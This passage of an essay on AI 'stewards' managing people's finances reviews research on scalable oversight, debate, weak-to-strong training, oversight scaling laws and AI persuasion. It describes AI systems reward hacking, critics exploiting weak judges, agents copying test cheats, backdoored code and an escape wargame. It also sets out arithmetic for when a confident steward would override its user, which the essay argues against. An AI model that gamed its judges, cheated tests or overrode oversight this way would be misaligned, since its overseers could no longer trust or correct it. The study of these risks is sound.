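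People may also fail to learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Among those with the assistant, the programmers who asked it for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. The study was small and covered a single short task, but it suggests that a steward could be designed to teach its user as it works.

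Losing a skill, such as shoeing horses, is often harmless. It becomes dangerous when the replacement might fail or turn against its users and too few people could step in. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating industrial control rooms takes away the routine work that keeps operators in practice, but still leaves them to handle emergencies. Similarly, an AI steward that handed back control in a financial crisis would leave an out-of-practice user to make especially hard decisions.

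Whole societies could lose their ability to take over in the same way. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humans could lose influence without any AI seeking power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As machines replace people in more roles, that need shrinks, and so does the pressure to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each system with its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

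*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have already ceded authority, and suggests tracking human influence over time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that people could keep formal authority while losing effective influence. Spears's right to petition was formal authority of this kind. Under the paper's definition, disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence, so preserving those means would matter a lot even if dependence kept growing.

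There are good objections to these scenarios. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two of them, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside the gradual loss of human influence. Voters, unions and courts might well interrupt that progress. People can also depend on others without being powerless. City dwellers depend completely on farmers but do not take orders from them, partly because there are many farmers and anyone can buy from another. A million households that depended on one steward would have less protection, particularly if the banks had closed their branches and dismissed the staff who could process a payment by hand. Keeping those staff would look like a waste of money until somebody needed them.

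### Dismissing a good steward

The conservators' fears for Spears had some basis. Rich and vulnerable people attract swindlers, who may well start by advising them to get rid of the guardian. If an AI steward blocked a fraudulent transfer, the fraudster could persuade the user to replace it that same day with an app the fraudster preferred. A public body could also respond to a rumour by shutting down an AI system that ran the power grid well.

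A steward might conclude from this that it should sometimes refuse to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyses that choice. If an AI is unsure what a person wants and the person judges well, it does best to let them switch it off, because their decision gives it information about what they want. This reason weakens as the person's judgement becomes less reliable.

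Suppose a steward has a plan that will either gain the user $10,000 or lose them $20,000, and thinks the chance of a gain is *p*. If it defers to a user who makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, the average result in dollars is 10,000*p*(1 − *e*) − 20,000(1 − *p*)*e*.

| Steward's confidence in the plan (*p*) | Average gain if it acts alone | Average gain if the user never errs | User error rate above which acting alone looks better |
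|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $4,000 | $8,000 | 33% |
| 95% | $8,500 | $9,500 | 10% |
| 99% | $9,700 | $9,900 | 2% |

A steward that is 99% confident would therefore override anyone who errs more than one time in 50, and everyone errs that often. The arithmetic is correct if the confidence is justified, but users need the off switch most when it isn't, and a steward that is mistaken about their interests could be just as sure. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to undermine legitimate human oversight even when they are confident in their own reasoning. Under this rule, people will sometimes dismiss a model that is right, but they will also be able to correct one that is wrong. That tradeoff seems right while nobody can reliably tell the two situations apart.

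The steward also shouldn't decide whether a user is under someone's influence. It could claim that any friend who criticised it was influencing the user, as people in the 2014 hearing claimed about Spears's boyfriend. A court, or a relative the user had named in advance, could hear the steward's argument and decide instead.

Most of the danger in dismissing a steward comes from what happens afterwards, so the law could treat the dismissal and the transfer of control separately. The user could stop the steward immediately and without giving a reason, while the bank kept paying the rent and other regular bills. Giving a new agent control of the savings could take a week and include a call to the named relative. A swindler would gain little from the dismissal alone, and a user who had acted in anger could switch the steward back on. Some users would lose money if markets fell during that week,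 but the delay would be much shorter than the seven years Spears waited.

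## Experiments with overseers weaker than the AI they judge

A user can dismiss an AI steward for any reason, but needs to judge its work to know whether dismissal is justified. Guardianship offers little evidence on how to judge a far more capable agent, but AI researchers can study the problem in experiments. They give a strong model an overseer that is worse at the task, and choose tasks where the researchers know the right answers but the overseer doesn't. This work is called scalable oversight, and its results so far are mixed.

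### Training on a weaker model's answers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when a weak model teaches a strong one. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. To measure how well the large model could have done, they also trained another copy of it on the correct answers.

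They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered 15 of 30 points, or half the gap. A student that only matched its teacher would recover none of it.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it was trained on labels from a model at roughly GPT-2's level. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also trained it to be confident in its own predictions. The usual explanation is that a strong model already has much of the ability the task requires, so the labels only have to elicit it. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this idea mathematically.

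Theory also suggests limits. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the teacher must itself be fairly accurate, and a student that trains for too long starts to learn the teacher's mistakes. Earlier explanations assume the student has some advantage, such as greater capacity or an early end to training, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) asks whether that advantage is necessary. Researchers are still working out why the method works, so it is hard to predict when it will fail.

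This is fairly encouraging for overseeing a steward. If a strong model has the ability to tell whether a plan serves the user, people's flawed judgements might be enough to bring that ability out. But the method did poorly at predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, which was the task closest to judging a steward's work among those Burns and colleagues tried.

The researchers also gave two reasons their test was probably too easy. First, a future system will know a great deal about how people judge things, so it may learn to predict what its overseer would approve instead of what is true, while GPT-4 had less chance to learn how a small model goes wrong. Second, GPT-4 had read plenty of human work on these tasks, and knowledge that no human has may be harder to draw out. The researchers also needed the correct answers to calculate how much of the gap they had recovered.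 A steward's overseer would not have those answers, and so would not know whether the figure was 80% or 20%.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, human or AI, decides which is right. They hoped that a judge who could not have found the flaw in a clever argument alone would recognise it when the other side pointed it out. Lawyers in Nevada who challenge a guardianship petition give judges similar help.

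Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong. In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge had not seen, but it helped less or not at all when the judge had all the evidence. In these experiments, debate therefore did more to make up for a judge's missing information than for a judge's lesser ability.

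Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate with no information hidden. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The last column of the table shows how much debate changed the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

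| Task | Debaters, with share solved alone | Judge, with share solved alone | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 74% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65% | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 68% | gpt-oss-20B, 59% | +1.4, possibly chance |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65% | Qwen3-4B, 52% | −0.2, possibly chance |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 63% | Gemini 3 Flash, 13% | +14.0 |
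| Logic | Opus 4.6, 61% | Opus 4.5, 29% | +15.7 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was hardly better than the judge. The judge also checked much less once it had a critic, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but a regulator could test for both conditions before relying on an AI adviser. A single critique produced most of the benefit, so the adviser would not need to argue at length.

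Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with human judges. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading the debate, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. Guessing would also score 50%, so debate corrected some mistakes but did not make people reliable. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%.

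Results for AI judges were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. When all the judges on a panel were alike, those in a minority with the right answer switched answers more often than those in a minority with the wrong answer. The pattern reversed on panels of different judges, which is a reason not to staff a steward's review panel with copies of one model.

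Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two AI consultants work through their differences step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges' results 2.8% and 3.7% worse. A judge who relies on the consultants' agreement also has no protection if the consultants share a mistake or an interest.

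### Training a model to satisfy its judge

In those experiments, nobody trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts. A developer might well do so, and such training rewards a model for exploiting the judge's weaknesses, a problem researchers call *reward hacking*.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes training a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge that could solve only about two-thirds of them itself. When the Gemini model trained without a critic, the judge's marks kept rising while the share of correct answers eventually fell. In the debate version, the Gemini model also played a critic that was rewarded when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.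 Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

The gain was small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer. The longer peak matters more in practice, because a developer without the true answers cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques. Its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training probably leads to such exploitation by default. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), with easier problems, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Relying on debate training for a steward would be premature when two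 similar experiments gave conflicting results on whether it makes a judge easier to fool.

### How the odds change with the skill gap

All of these experiments compare a few overseers with a few agents. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap widens. They treated oversight as a contest and gave each side an Elo rating, the scale that chess players use. If the agent's rating at evading oversight is *A* and the overseer's rating at catching it is *O*, the overseer's chance of winning is

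*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*A* − *O*)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the agent wins 50% of the time. It wins about 9% of the time if the agent is rated 400 points higher, and about 1% if the agent is rated 800 points higher.

These ratings measure skill at one contest, and general ability improves that skill more in some contests than in others. In the model, a system needs some minimum general ability to play at all. Above that minimum, its skill rises linearly with general ability until it plays perfectly and more ability no longer helps, as happens in noughts and crosses.

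Suppose an agent is 400 points above its overseer in general ability, and the two would be evenly matched if they were equally able. If each point of general ability adds a quarter of a point to the agent's skill at evasion, the agent is 100 points ahead and the overseer wins 36% of the time. The overseer's win rate falls to 9% if each point of general ability adds a full point of evasion skill, and to 1% if it adds two.

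Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other and estimated how often oversight would succeed at a 400-point gap in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden killer by discussion | Helps both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side | Helps the judge, hardly helps debaters | 51.7% |
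| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program that passes its tests | Helps the agent, hardly helps the overseer | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Helps the overseer, hardly helps the agent | 9.4% |

The overseer's 51.7% success rate in debate barely beats guessing, which would be right half the time. It is much higher than the rates in the other games, but random play would almost never win those. In the coding game, more capable models succeeded more often because more of their backdoors worked. The working backdoors were no harder to spot, which makes the result less bleak. In the wargame, greater ability barely helped the escaping AI, so the overseer's own lack of skill was probably the main problem.

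A wide gap in ability might be easier to cross in steps. People could check a slightly stronger AI and, once they trusted it, use it to check a stronger one, but every step would have to succeed. Suppose the final agent is 800 points more able than the first overseer, each point of general ability adds a point of skill on both sides, and an overseer beats an equally able agent 10 times in 11. Checking the final agent directly then works 9% of the time. With two steps, each works 50% of the time, so both work 25% of the time. Four steps is the best number in this example, and all four work 33% of the time. If the overseer has no advantage over an equally able agent, adding steps lowers the chance of success.

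These estimates need a lot of caution. The models in the study spanned only 274 points of general ability, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extrapolate beyond the data. The researchers told the models to misbehave, and took the models' general ability ratings from a website where people vote for the answers they prefer. The calculation also treats each step as independent, although a model might well miss the same faults as the model that checked it. The differences between the games are probably more informative than the percentages.

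### Judges who reward convincing work

A judge's approval is useful only if it depends on the quality of the work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems competed with skilled human persuaders over text chat. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, the AI systems moved people 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

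The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from saying more. They averaged 294 words a reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to human length and speed, they made about 12 such claims and did no better than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people felt their partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

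Training a steward on the approval of such a judge could teach it to hide a proposal's weaknesses among many facts. A length limit should help, since it removed the AI's advantage here and stopped the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment from overwhelming its judge. A regulator could require a steward to justify selling a house in 150 words and link each claim to an outside record. The limit would hurt some good plans that take longer to explain.

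The people in these experiments were giving opinions on policy or deciding whether to donate, and had little reason to look anything up. An auditor with bank statements should be harder to fool. The effect on opinions also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, though that would be little help to someone who had already approved the sale. On the other hand, the AI was unfamiliar to participants and the conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, while a steward might talk to its user every day for years.

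### When the answer key is wrong

Expert judges can also make mistakes when nobody is trying to persuade them. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The researchers had initially marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but the specialists rechecked them and found subtle errors in their own solutions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also found faulty evaluations when experts re-graded leading physics benchmarks.

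Training on the original answer key would have penalised correct work and rewarded the experts' mistakes. Similarly, an accountant who marked down every legal deduction they had never heard of could teach a steward to offer what the accountant expected. The better the steward was at predicting those expectations, the harder it would be for the accountant to examine.

The specialists recognised their errors once the model's different answer led them to look again. Disagreement can therefore help experts decide where to spend their limited time, even when the other party is more capable. It does not help when both make the same error, because the specialists would not have rechecked an answer that matched a faulty key.

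### Using AI systems to watch one another

If people cannot judge a steward's work, they will probably ask other AI systems to do it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when agents see each other cheat. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the test. Agents could read a record of their teammates' work. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when it contained a cheat marked as accepted.

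The cheat spread despite being rejected. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Even a rejected cheat showed them how to pass the test. In networks of 256 agents, where nobody marked any work as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The reviewer did its job almost perfectly but did not contain the cheating. A company that finds one of its stewards cheating should therefore reject the cheat and also delete it from anything other agents can read. Bringing in new agents also helps. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record was empty, but this difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

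Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after a second. In another experiment, where the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

Not all models behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one model's good behavior doesn't guarantee the same from others by its developer. The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them the researcher planted the first cheat.

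An AI monitor has to read other agents' misconduct to catch it, so it would be sensible to give the monitor no work of its own, clear its memory often and use a different model from the one it watches. The debate experiments suggest that the monitor should also be better than the judge at spotting bad work, since otherwise it may only give the judge an excuse to stop checking.

### Does a cleverer agent cost more?

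The economist Robin Hanson thinks decades of economic research on agents should make people less worried about clever ones. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* answers the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that capable systems would pursue easily measured substitutes for what people want, and that some would gather influence until people lost control.

An agent can often earn more than the minimum it would accept, because the principal cannot see everything it knows and does. Economists call the extra an *agency rent*. Hanson pointed out that standard models typically predict modest rents, even though they already assume perfectly rational agents. He imagined a rich 12-year-old who needs someone to manage the estate, and doubted that the child would do worse by choosing a cleverer manager.

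Hanson's child is in effect a ward, and a ward can be better off with a cleverer manager even if that manager skims off more. Suppose one manager earns the child $10,000 a year and skims off $1,000, while a cleverer one earns $30,000 and skims off $10,000. The second takes ten times as much, but the child ends up with $20,000 instead of $9,000.

In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed economic models of principals and agents. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they can't be used to estimate how likely an agent is to do something harmful that its principal never thought of. The conclusions often change when the assumptions change slightly,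 and nearly all the models assume that a court will enforce the contract.

Christiano told them that his scenario did not need unusually high rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents and use the accumulated wealth and influence later. In the example above, a million children would each be better off with the cleverer manager, but if that manager were a single AI system, it would collect $10 billion a year.

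Hanson replied that he had only put the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different. He wrote that every theory makes assumptions, and that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do. If the standard models explained those cases badly, economists would have had good reason to build better ones. His argument seems fair for the gaps between people, but economists have had no cases of a much larger gap to explain.

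Newer work on contracts with AI does little to fill this gap. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that existing theory already covers agents that secretly pursue their own goals. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) shows that inspection can solve the problem when it is affordable and reveals what the agent chose. Both papers are mainly about information the principal lacks. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) assumes the principal can observe the quality of the work. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal understands the world correctly and the agent doesn't.

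Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, answered Hanson with real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Edward V of England was 12 when his protector deposed him, probably had him killed, and became Richard III. A ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Commenters objected that Armstrong had picked out the disasters and should have compared how often child and adult rulers lost their thrones, but nobody supplied those figures. The objection doesn't undermine Armstrong's main point, which is that agents in economic models behave tolerably because courts or rivals would punish them if they didn't. Hanson's argument therefore depends on the agent being unable to weaken those restraints.

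Even human guardians have some influence over the courts that supervise them. April Parks's judges relied on documents she had written, and judges in New York needed the guardians they were supposed to discipline. An AI steward would also write its own filings, and if the court used the same model to summarise them, the summaries would not be an independent check.

Contracts depend on someone noticing a breach, and they are usually incomplete, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Kolt and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) both conclude that incentive pay does not influence an AI agent. Somebody still has to judge whether an AI's training worked, even if, as one commenter on Carlier and Davidson's article suggested, training is the real contract and needs no court because it determines what the AI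 tries to do.

Carlier and Davidson also argued that if people could not enforce contracts with AI systems, they would quickly notice and stop using them. Another commenter doubted this, and the Ayudando guardianship case supports the doubt. Ayudando's officers stole for almost ten years while courts and federal agencies kept sending them clients.

Competition between agents should keep rents down. Carlier and Davidson first wrote that agents were bound to earn some rents, but softened this after a reader, Wei Dai, pointed out that competition might remove them. But rivals restrain a steward only if users can tell which one serves them better and the rivals don't act together. Hanson lists hidden actions, a lack of substitutes and easy coordination between agents among the things that make agents more costly. Copies of one dominant steward could meet all three conditions, and Vaid's agents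 spread a cheat through a network without anyone organising it. So one can accept Hanson's reading of the economics and still expect AI stewards to be an especially hard case.

### Where checking is easier than doing

A weak overseer has the best chance of judging correctly when work is much easier to check than to do. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to solve. The most impressive example is computer-checked proof, in which an AI system writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean and a program confirms that each step follows from the rules. The number of claims and the tone of the argument don't affect whether the proof passes.

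Chandra and colleagues cite two famous problems that AI agents have solved with proofs of this kind. One concerns whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, and the other concerns when random connections form an endless network. People who could never have found either proof can rely on both. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means, but that is usually much less work than following the proof.

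Parts of a steward's work are like this, though each job tends to have a part that isn't.

| Steward's job | Fairly easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Paying bills | The bank's record of who received how much | Whether the service was worth buying |
| Filing a tax return | The arithmetic, using figures from the employer and bank | Whether a different arrangement would have suited the user better |
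| Investing savings | The fees, and whether the steward kept within agreed limits | Whether the risks were sensible |
| Arranging medical care | Whether the appointments took place | Whether the user heard a fair account of the alternatives |
| Handling messages | Whether a test message got through | Whether the steward is gradually changing whom the user talks to |

Most of a steward's individual actions would probably be easy to check, because so many would be payments and bookings. The decisions that could do the most harm are mainly in the last column. Chandra and colleagues make a related point about physics, where a calculation with a checkable answer comes only after someone has chosen a theory and a question worth asking. Similarly, a steward has already decided what to aim for and which options to mention by the time it produces a figure that anyone can check.

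We also learn least from the experiments about that kind of work. Elasky and colleagues used code and puzzles, and Kenton and colleagues used mathematics, because researchers need known answers to measure whether oversight succeeds. Kenton and colleagues list some tasks without known answers, all of which a steward might do: summarising long documents or records of an agent's work, open-ended research, and weighing conflicting values.

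An overseer can make some of the work easier to check by insisting on simpler plans. A user could tell the steward to put savings into a cheap index fund, which holds a standard list of shares, instead of a long series of hedged trades. If the steward expected the trades to earn 6% and the fund 5.5%, someone with $200,000 would give up $1,000 a year for a plan that an ordinary accountant could check. That seems a reasonable price when nobody else can tell whether the extra half a percentage point is real. In medicine, the simpler plan might be a worse treatment, and far fewer people would accept it.
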